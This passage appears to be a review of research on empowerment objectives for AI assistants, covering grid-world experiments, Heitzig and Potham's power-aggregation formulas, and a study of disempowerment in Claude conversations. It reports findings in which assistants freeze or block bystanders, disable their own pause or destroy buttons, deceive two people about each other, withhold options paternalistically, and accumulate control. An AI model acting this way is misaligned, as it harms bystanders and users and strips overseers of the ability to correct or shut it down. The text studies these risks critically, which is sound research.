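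In the first test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader has to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper stood on the switch if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In the second test, the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader can fetch it alone. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go, but a helper with a long horizon kept out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the method from Du and colleagues with horizons of one, three and twelve steps. It opened the door only with a horizon of three and blocked the corridor with horizons of three and twelve, so none of these horizons worked in both tests.

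For two larger games they used an even simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. In one game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The leader's score averaged 55 percent of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 percent with a partner that acted at random, and a helper that maximised the score did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from the chasers. They protected it better than helpers that received the leader's reward, probably because the reward changed only when a chaser caught the leader, while the measure gave feedback at every step. However, the measure is risky as a general goal because someone who knows exactly what they want next has a low score, and a helper could raise it by keeping them undecided.

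Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, returned to influence itself. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. To estimate it, they train one neural network to predict later states from the current situation and the person's action, and another to predict them without knowing the person's action. The assistant's reward depends on how much the action improved the prediction:

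$$r=\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a_H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Here s⁺ is a later state and a_H is the person's action. In OPEN, a person who picks door 1 enters room 1 with probability 1. An observer who didn't know the choice would give that room a probability of 0.25, so the reward is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. In OVERRIDDEN, both probabilities are 0.25 and the reward is zero. In NOISY, the reward is 1.49 bits when the door works and −1.32 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.64. The assistant can therefore detect when a person's choices no longer affect which room they enter, even if they still enter every room some of the time.

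Myers and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with simulated cooks that imitated recorded human play. The assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The figures are average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment (Myers) | Inferred reward | Spread of final states (Du) | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
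| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant based on the older stand-in for empowerment earned less than a tenth as much as one that acted at random, so using a poor estimate of someone's control can evidently be worse than using none.

They also prove that, in certain worlds, effective empowerment sets a floor under how well the person does:

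$$J\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

J is the person's average reward, 𝓔 is effective empowerment and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly, that every state is reachable and that the assistant takes a long enough view. The even spread is the least realistic of these assumptions, as it was for Ji and colleagues. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised the family's options might try to prevent them from having the child.

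*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same objective to language models that write code. These assistants often make a useful suggestion, then write functions the programmer didn't want. Training the assistant to increase the programmer's influence encourages it to leave decisions about what to write to the programmer, and programmers in a user study preferred it to a baseline assistant. But a study of only the programmer can't show how the assistant affected a colleague who works on the same code.

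### Adding a bystander

Myers and colleagues say developers must take care over whose empowerment they maximise, but their own work assumes a single person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), since revised and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a second person. In both versions, the assistant serves a *user* while a *bystander* pursues their own goal in the same place.

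In the first version, the user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star. Their goals don't conflict, because both can stand on the star at once and neither reward depends on the other. However, both may need the same corridor, and they can't walk through each other, walls or the boxes that only the assistant can move.

Four example grids show how the bystander can lose control:

- *A box left in the way.* The assistant can push and pull boxes. To free the user, it pushes a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in a hallway. It could pull the box back afterwards, but it gains nothing by doing so.
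- *A push that can't be undone.* Here the assistant can only push. It helped the user less than before, but the bystander lost about as much control.
- *Changes from a distance.* The assistant has no body and can move any box. It can no longer block anyone by standing in the way, but the boxes are enough.
- *Direct restraint.* The assistant can also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more and more often during training, though its only objective was the user's empowerment.

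Yang and colleagues got the same result with empowerment, Du and colleagues' stand-in for it, and two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues. Weakening the assistant made it less useful but no less harmful to the bystander. Penalizing the assistant for changes it can't reverse wouldn't have helped much in the first grid either, because it could always have pulled the box back.

The user didn't always benefit from what the bystander lost. Yang and colleagues point out that in the first grid, the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. But nothing in the objective favoured the outcome that left the bystander free.

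### How often it happens

The researchers had designed those grids by hand. The revised paper tests each type of assistant more broadly, on 100 layouts of five by five cells. A person's control is how much their moves influence where they are three steps later. The bystander counts as disempowered if they have less control with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to help the user reach a particular goal.

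| What the assistant can do | Layouts with a loss when it maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts with a loss when it pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and move nearby boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper calls the second objective goal inference, but the assistant is given the user's goal and has nothing to infer. This makes the result more worrying, because assistance games are meant to prevent assistants from misunderstanding their users. Here the assistant had the user's exact goal and still took control from the bystander in about half the layouts or more. Better inference would not fix this, because the goal leaves out the bystander's interests.

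The ability to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58 to 96 percent for assistants that pursued the user's goal, and lowered it from 31 to 27 percent for those that maximised empowerment. The rate rose for the goal-pursuing assistants because a moving bystander may step into the user's path at any point, while one frozen off the path cannot, and the assistant incurs no penalty for freezing it.

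For empowerment, the drop of four layouts in a hundred is small enough to be chance, but there are good reasons not to expect a rise like the other one. The assistant counts only what the user can do in the next three steps, so a bystander on the other side of the grid doesn't affect that count. Freezing a nearby bystander could even reduce the user's options, because a person who can't move is an obstacle. The comparison has also changed. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too, so the bystander starts with less control to lose.

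In the hand-designed grid, an assistant froze the bystander more and more often, so an assistant with an empowerment objective can still restrain a bystander. The 27 percent figure therefore does not show that such an assistant is safe to trust with the power to do so.

### Why an earlier test found it nearly everywhere

In the first version of the paper, the bystander lost control in 106 of 110 layouts, or 96 percent. This rate is not directly comparable to the 43 and 56 percent in the table, because the 110 layouts were all variations of a single grid. Yang and colleagues moved the key and the goal but left the walls, boxes and starting positions unchanged. The assistant couldn't see anyone's goal and estimated empowerment as if the user moved at random, so it faced nearly the same problem each time. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing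 the box into place.

The 110 layouts therefore show that the result in that grid hardly depends on where people want to go, but not how common such grids are. The newer test varies the layout itself, and many layouts have no corridor that one box can close. Yang and colleagues say in the first version that disempowerment requires such a bottleneck.

The two tests also define a loss differently. The earlier one compares the end of the assistant's training with the beginning, and counts a loss only if the user's empowerment rises while the bystander's falls. The newer one compares the trained assistant with a random one.

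Even the newer rates don't estimate how often this would happen in a hospital or an office. Every layout starts with the user trapped, so the assistant has to rearrange something to help, which gives it more chances to get in the bystander's way. The rates also count any loss above zero, however small. If the estimates contain random error, an assistant with no effect could show a loss in up to half of the layouts, so the rates near 50 percent are hard to interpret without the sizes of the losses. Such error can't explain the 96 percent rate or the statistically significant losses in the hand-designed grids.

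Other features of the test could hide losses. Walking from one corner of the grid to the opposite one takes eight steps, so a measure that looks three steps ahead misses an obstacle farther along the route. The simulation also estimates a person's control by making everyone move at random, including the assistant. If the assistant actually waited beside an open corridor and blocked it whenever the bystander approached, the bystander would still score almost as well as if the corridor were unguarded, because an assistant moving at random would rarely block it at the right moment. The estimate mostly reflects how the assistant has left the boxes and walls, rather than what it would do next.

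Yang and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, but it can exceed effective empowerment, although they describe it as a lower bound on that too. For someone in OPEN who always goes to room 1, the estimate would be 2 bits, while effective empowerment would be 0.

The simulated people are also much less resourceful than real ones. The user and the bystander first learn to reach their goals alongside an assistant that acts at random. The researchers then fix both policies and train the assistant, so a bystander who finds the hallway shut can't learn a better route, complain or ask the user to stop the assistant. Real people would do all of these, which might reduce the loss. They might also stop going near the hallway, in which case a record of their movements would show no conflict.

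The random assistant is a poor reference case here too, because in a layout where random pushes often free the bystander, a trained assistant that leaves the boxes alone would appear to have done harm.

### What the theorem proves

The revised paper also contains a theorem about when the bystander loses control. The theorem adds up local losses over the states that the assistant visits and places a bound on the size of all other effects combined. If the total local loss exceeds this bound, the bystander ends up with less control overall.

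These assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. To apply the theorem to a real building, one must already know that the assistant's choices reduce the bystander's control in certain places and that nothing elsewhere makes up for the loss. With that knowledge, one would hardly need a proof. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what one would have to measure. The experiments help more than the theorem to explain why an assistant that helps the user would end up in those places at all, which is the harder question.

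Each local loss compares whole futures, so adding local losses together could count the same loss more than once. Suppose the bystander has 1 bit of influence each day a corridor is clear and none when a box blocks it. The assistant leaves a box there on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas the comparison policy would clear the corridor every morning. The bystander loses 3 bits in total.

| Comparison made on each day | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Sum |
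|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts today and the other policy takes over tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The assistant acts from today until Wednesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first comparison gives the correct total because it counts, for each day, only the loss caused by what the assistant did that day. The second counts Wednesday's loss three times. It also makes the theorem pointless, because Monday's figure already equals the total loss that the theorem is supposed to establish. Local losses can therefore be added up only if each is measured by changing a single action and then returning to the comparison policy.

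### Serving both people at once

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{joint}}=I(A^U;S^U)+I(A^B;S^B)$$

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) claimed in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that extensions of empowerment to several people let an assistant empower one person without harming another. Their longer paper supports only part of this claim. They trained assistants with the joint objective on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost control, and report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest. (The appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would make it 48 percent.) But the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user.

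The effect on the bystander was also small. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2 percent above the level with a random assistant. In the others it ended 0.6 percent below it, a difference that could be due to chance. The joint objective mostly prevented the loss and did little else to help the bystander. In the original hand-designed grid, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

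Yang and colleagues treat the user's lower reward as a consequence of protecting the bystander. That may be partly right, but they also remark that the assistant in the hand-designed grid could have helped the user just as well without blocking the hallway. If so, an assistant with the joint objective could have protected the bystander without lowering the user's reward. The trained assistant did not find that solution, so some of the loss may come from imperfect training or from the way the simulation estimates empowerment.

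In a building with many people, the joint objective would require the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues doubt is realistic. Adding the scores also allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. Suppose an assistant can give the user and the bystander access to four rooms each, or give the user sixteen and the bystander two. The first arrangement scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits and the second 4 + 1 = 5, so the assistant would choose the second, leaving the bystander with half as many rooms as under the first.

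## An AI objective built on the power of all the people affected

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that makes it harder to offset one person's loss with another's gain. It replaces empowerment with a measure of how likely people are to get what they want, allowing for their mistakes. The AI system works from a list of things people might want, without guessing what anyone currently wants, and tries to keep as many of them as possible within everyone's reach.

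### What one person can attain

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in room 3. The *goal-attainment capability* of person h for goal g is

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state, and γ_h is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. The average depends on how the person acts when they have this goal, how the system acts, and how other people act across all the goals they might have. Suppose one meeting slot is left, a colleague also wants it half the time, and a coin toss settles any conflict. The person's capability for getting the slot is then 0.75, before discounting.

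Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms. The capability must depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 once they have reached it, and below 1 until then. The other three axioms concern the capabilities in the possible next states. The current capability depends only on these and rises continuously with them, and a next state that two situations share cannot affect which situation ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham prove that the axioms require some kind of average over the next states, but many kinds satisfy them. The plain average multiplied by γ_h is the simplest, and they call it a pragmatic choice.

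A person's *individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits. The axioms fix the formula piece by piece:

- *The sum.* All goals count alike, more capability always means more power, unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which ranks higher.
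- *An exponent ζ above 1.* Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.
- *The same exponent everywhere.* Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher.
- *The logarithm.* If a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their power is the sum of the two scores.

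The proof of the last step has a gap because it assumes that the capability for reaching two goals together is the product of the separate capabilities. If each goal takes one step and γ_h is 0.9, the product is 0.81. But the person reaches both goals in the same step, so the formula for capability gives 0.9. The assumption holds if discounting is negligible and all goals concern final states. Otherwise the logarithm is a pragmatic choice too.

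The axioms do not determine how large ζ should be. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 for its symmetry. With ζ = 2, if the final outcomes are the only goals, a person who can pick any of four outcomes has 2 bits of power, and a person who gets one of the four at random has −2 bits.

### The hall again

Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, so being in the hall counts as a goal the person has already achieved. With ζ = 2 and almost no discounting, the scores are as follows.

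| Case | Sum over the five goals | Individual power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 | 2.32 | 2 |
| LOCKED | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1.58 | 1 |
| NOISY | 1 + 4 × 0.7² = 2.96 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| OVERRIDDEN | 1 + 4 × 0.25² = 1.25 | 0.32 | 0 |
| PERMITTED | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 | 2.32 | 2 |

LOCKED and NOISY are nearly equal, and the exponent ζ determines which is higher. LOCKED stays at 1.58 bits, while NOISY falls from 1.74 bits at ζ = 1.5 to 1.25 at ζ = 3. They tie at ζ = 1.94. Choosing the exponent therefore means judging how much reliability matters compared with variety.

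The new measure does better than empowerment when people misunderstand their options. In the hall that always sends people to the next room along, someone who trusts the signs on the doors has 2 bits of empowerment but 0 bits of individual power. This is because the only goal they can attain is staying in the hall. If the doors have no signs, the person has 0.32 bits of individual power, as in OVERRIDDEN.

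Trivial options are still a problem, because the score depends on the list of goals. If only rooms are on the list, the control panel with 1,024 shades of lighting scores 0.32 bits, below the 2.32 bits of the panel that lets people choose the room. If every combination of room and shade is a goal, the lighting panel scores 8 bits. Heitzig and Potham accept that the choice of list can distort the result or let someone manipulate it. One of their remedies is to make every possible state a goal, which removes the designer's discretion but counts every shade of lighting in full.

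### From one person to everyone

To combine people's scores into the *present aggregate power*, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The less power someone has, the larger their term in the sum, and a larger sum lowers P. The parameter ξ sets how much weight the formula gives to people with little power.

Several of the axioms are familiar from the previous step. People are interchangeable, a gain for anyone raises P, and people unaffected by a change don't influence its ranking. Equal delays for everyone leave the ranking unchanged, and with only one person, the scores of unrelated situations are added together. Two axioms are specific to groups. Adding an infinitely powerful person leaves P unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. Heitzig and Potham prove that only this formula satisfies all the axioms, up to the choice of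 unit and the value of ξ, which can be any positive number.

The sum of bits was higher when the user had sixteen rooms and the bystander had two than when each had four. But with ξ = 2, and counting only the rooms, P is higher for the equal split, at 3 compared with 1.98 for the unequal one.

The formula also protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes 2⁻² = ¼, so the sum is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's contribution rises to 2⁰ = 1. The other three contribute more than 0 however powerful they become, so the sum is now above 1 and P has fallen. In general, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, gains to k others who start at 1 bit can never make up for one person's drop from 1 bit to 0.

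With four others, however, raising each from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 is enough. With a thousand, an extra 0.0022 bits each is enough. The rule therefore hardly protects one resident of a city, though it does protect a member of a small team. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the system's objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

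P also falls whenever the population grows, because each new person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum. With ξ = 2, one person with 2 bits gives a P of 4, and two such people give a P of 3. A system that could influence the birth rate would have a reason to lower it. Heitzig and Potham say that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are unsolved problems for very large applications.

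### Later power and uncertain power

The long-term score L covers all future moments and all the ways events might turn out:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right],\qquad D=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

Here D adds up people's lack of power now and at every later step, with k counting the steps from now. The system's own discount factor, γ_r, sets how much the future matters. A larger η favours steady power over time, and a larger ρ favours certainty. For both time and uncertainty, the axioms allow a formula that is neutral towards variation, one that rewards it or one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the formula that penalises variation in both cases, because they want the system to make people's power steadier and more certain. Setting ρ to 1 also lets a computer calculate L one step at a time.

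For example, if η and ρ are 1 and there is no discounting, two periods at P = 2 give a score of 1, while a period at P = 1 followed by one at P = 3 gives 0.68.

The sum over time is dangerous because it can lead the system to prefer the end of the world. Every further moment adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers L. Suppose one person could keep 2 bits of power for a very long time, with γ_r at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1. The sum is then about 0.25/0.01 = 25, and L is −4.64. If the world instead ended at once in a final state where the person can attain nothing more, the sum would have a single term of 1 and L would be 0, which is higher.

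A designer can prevent this by letting the final state repeat indefinitely. The early ending then has a sum of 100 and an L of −6.64, which is correctly the worse score. Heitzig and Potham do this when they analyse a destroy button, but the sum in their general definition of L ends at the final state.

### A policy that maximises only softly

The system does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses action a with a probability proportional to

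$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)},\qquad Q(a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]$$

where the average is over the states that might follow. If β_r is 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it fully might sacrifice exactly those aspects. The exponential form is the standard one and does not follow from their axioms.

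Softness gives less protection when there are many actions. Suppose one action is good and a thousand others each score one bit lower. With β_r at 5, the system picks one of the worse actions 97 percent of the time. The result therefore depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions, just as measures of freedom depend on how one divides it into options.

### Behaviour with a proof behind it

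Heitzig and Potham prove what such a system would do in a few very small models, each with a single person. One concerns the number of options to offer. The person's chance of picking the option they want from a menu of k is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h}+k-1}$$

where β_h measures how reliably they choose. The menu that gives the person the most power has about (e^{β_h} − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19.

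| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Having a best menu size is an improvement over maximising empowerment, which would keep adding options for ever. But when ζ is 2, a person with the "best" menu picks the wrong option nearly half the time. Most people would probably prefer the menu with four options. For any sufficiently reliable chooser, the chance of picking correctly at the best size is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, so 90 percent accuracy would require a ζ of about 10.

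The system also asks for confirmation. Suppose the person wants task A or task B, gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and has a γ_h of 0.99. If they contradict their order when asked to confirm it, the procedure starts again. Obeying at once gives a capability of 0.891 for either task. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, because both answers must be wrong for the system to do the wrong task. Asking twice lowers it slightly to 0.958, because the extra delay and chances of contradiction outweigh the gain in accuracy. The system therefore asks once and then obeys.

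If a perfectly rational person is unsure what the system will do, a binding commitment by the system to the plan it would have followed anyway never reduces that person's power and usually increases it. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), gives an example with two buttons and two tasks. With ζ = 2, a rational person has 1 bit of power over the tasks if the system has promised which button triggers which task. If the system responds to the buttons but has not explained them, the person can only guess and has −1 bit. If the system simply does task A, the person has 0 bits, so this measure rates unexplained buttons as worse than no buttons.

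The 2025 model also distinguishes PERMITTED from OPEN, because it assumes that people plan as if the system will take the worst action it has not ruled out. The system in PERMITTED could stop the person at any door, so all four doors look equally bad and the person picks one at random. Even if the system never interferes, the person reaches the room they want a quarter of the time and scores 0.32 bits instead of 2.32. To restore the other 2 bits, the system would have to give up its power to interfere.

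This comes close to what republicans want from a measure, but it assumes that people are unusually fearful. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the assumption for the incentive it creates rather than for its realism. In the 2026 version, designers supply their own model of people's beliefs. If they model someone who thinks the system is equally likely to stop them at every door, that person will still choose the door they want, so PERMITTED again scores 2.32.

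### Whether people could still switch it off

Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility, which includes accepting correction and shutdown, will follow from their objective, so that designers needn't add it separately. They test this in a model where a system can disable its pause button, its destroy button or both. Working buttons give the person more choices, but the person loses the system's help while it is paused, and permanently if they destroy it.

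They conclude that the system will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. However, their proof treats power as a number of goals, whereas their formulas measure it in bits. If we redo the calculation in bits, with ξη = 1 and ρ = 1, the system prefers a working pause button to no buttons only if

$$\gamma_r\,p\,(R-1)<1$$

Here p is the chance at each step that the person will have the system paused, and R is how many times more goals they can attain with its help than without it. If R is at most 2, the system always accepts the pause button. If R is 8 and γ_r is 0.99, it disables the button once p exceeds about 14 percent. If R is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

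The limit for the destroy button is much lower. With an eightfold benefit and a 1 percent chance of a pause, the system leaves this button working only if the chance that someone presses it is below about 0.04 percent per step. So a system that rates its own usefulness higher is less likely to let people stop it.

This is a serious weakness because R is the system's own estimate. People most need an off-switch when a system is wrong about how much it helps them, and a system that greatly overestimates its help is the most likely to disable the switch. People outside the system can't always tell whether its estimate is correct. This is a problem even if resisting a careless press could be defended when the system really does help that much, and even though asking for confirmation would be a milder way to prevent a careless press.

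Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy, which is to have the system assume that at each step it might break down or turn into a system that minimises human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it and, if it took the possibility of corruption seriously enough, to leave them a way to destroy it. They haven't recalculated the button model with this assumption, and someone would have to choose the assumed rate of corruption.

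### Predictions that remain guesses

Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal proof, that the system would tend to follow social norms such as driving on the right, since people who expect others to follow a norm would otherwise run into trouble. They expect it to usually divide resources equally, but not if power grows fast enough with resources. For example, if power in bits equals the square of a person's share and ξ is 1, the system gives everything to one person.

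The system might also gain more power than it gives. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each controlling some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The system hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches nobody can use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the people do, although they gain power at every step. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem. But the people become more dependent on the system's goodwill, and their scores may not reflect this.

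The most troubling prediction is that the system might deceive people about one another. The 2025 paper gives an example in which two people can each yield or insist. The figures are each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Insist | 1 | 1/6 |

If each person correctly predicts the other, one yields and has a 1/3 chance of success, while the other insists and is certain to succeed. But if the system persuades both that the other will insist, both yield, and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8, so the system has a reason to mislead them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a penalty for any gap between what people expect others to do and what others will do could discourage this. They also say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it happens only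 when it raises total power. That seems too generous, because the person who would have insisted is deceived into giving up a certain success.

### Protecting people from themselves

The objective gives a system a reason to withhold anything that could permanently reduce a person's power. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals, and having the pill lets them attain at most one more. With γ_r at 0.99, the system gives the person the pill only if the chance that the person will take it is below about one in a million per step.

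Few people would object to that, but the same calculation applies to a mountaineer's rope. If each step is a day, a serious climb carries a far higher risk of death, and the climb counts as only one goal among many. The system does not consider that the mountaineer has wanted to make the climb for years, and it would not consider a dying patient's settled wish to refuse treatment. If γ_r were 0.5, the limit for the pill would rise to about one in ten thousand, so the system would interfere less, but it would also give much less weight to losses that people suffer later.

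Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which the system learns what people are likely to want and gives those goals more weight. This would help the mountaineer, but it brings back the errors of goal inference. In experiments by Du and colleagues, for example, an assistant that inferred goals put a block on the goal itself.

### When the model or the measure is wrong

All the scores depend on a model of how people behave. Suppose the system believes that β_h is 3 and offers 19 options, but the person's real value is 2. They pick the right option only 29 percent of the time and have 0.69 bits of power, whereas a menu of six would have given them 1.09 bits. The error is worse in the hall where the system sends everyone to the next room along. If the model assumes that people have worked out the pattern, it scores their power at 2.32 bits, although they never reach the room they want.

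Such errors may not be random. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people and their possible goals, which they compare to wishful thinking. They therefore call for independent experts to attack the whole approach, including its world model.

Soft maximisation doesn't remove this risk, since an action that looks excellent because of a modelling error is still the most likely choice. It can also create new risks, because a soft policy gives every available action some probability. In the 2025 example with the boxes, some switches might destroy the world, and a system that holds such switches may eventually press one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could plan as if it will often make mistakes, so that it avoids collecting dangerous switches, but then act more precisely than it planned for.

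They also mention using the measure as a limit instead of a target. The system would serve its user as usual, but could take only actions after which it expects people's long-term power to be at least as high as if today's level continued. It would then have no reason to push a flawed measure to extremes. This seems safer, but the limit would be only as good as the model behind it, and a strict version might leave the system with no permissible action.

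### The evidence so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiment with a trained system, but Heitzig and Potham ran one in 2025, in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The system was not given the goal and counted every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. This shows that a system trained on the objective can learn to help a person in a simple case. The experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power between people because the grid had only one person in it, and the grid also had no off-switch.

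Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on faster estimation and empirical tests. Disempower-Grid, the set of simulated worlds in which Yang and colleagues measured bystanders' losses, would be a good place to start because it has two people with separate goals. Tests there would show whether the formula for P protects the bystander better than adding up empowerment does, and how much the user would lose.

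*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method in a larger environment, but it maximises the agent's own power instead of people's. The method steers the agent towards states from which it can carry out many skills. In the survival game Crafter, the agent built a house without being told to. The paper also reports that agents gathered resources and changed their surroundings, which is useful in a single-player game but could leave less for others in a shared world.

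## What has been measured in AI systems in use

Studies of AI systems in use measure things that are easier to observe than lost options, such as what people and assistants write to each other or how much influence an AI system has over a website. In a grid world, researchers can list every move a bystander could make and calculate what an assistant has taken away. They can't do this for someone who uses a chatbot at home, because most of what that person could have done is never recorded.

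### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

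These losses differ from the ones in the hall. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, even though nearly every door is locked. Someone in OPEN is situationally disempowered if they enter room 3 because an assistant falsely told them it was the exit, even though all four rooms were available. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered in this sense.

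A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. A doctor has this potential even without doing anything wrong.

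| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

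A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe" on each type of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

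Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports severe rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. If we include moderate cases, action distortion becomes the most common type, with about 13,200 conversations, compared with 7,900 for value judgments and 7,200 for reality. So it seems quite a few people let Claude make some important decisions, but very few let it make most of them.

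The share of conversations with at least moderate potential of some type varied greatly by topic. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent for health, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use Claude.

In one common pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and Claude supplied complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how long to wait before sending them. Some users came back to say they regretted sending the message and that it hadn't sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The real rates could well be higher, because people who regret following an assistant's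 advice often won't return to say so.

### How reliable the ratings are

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

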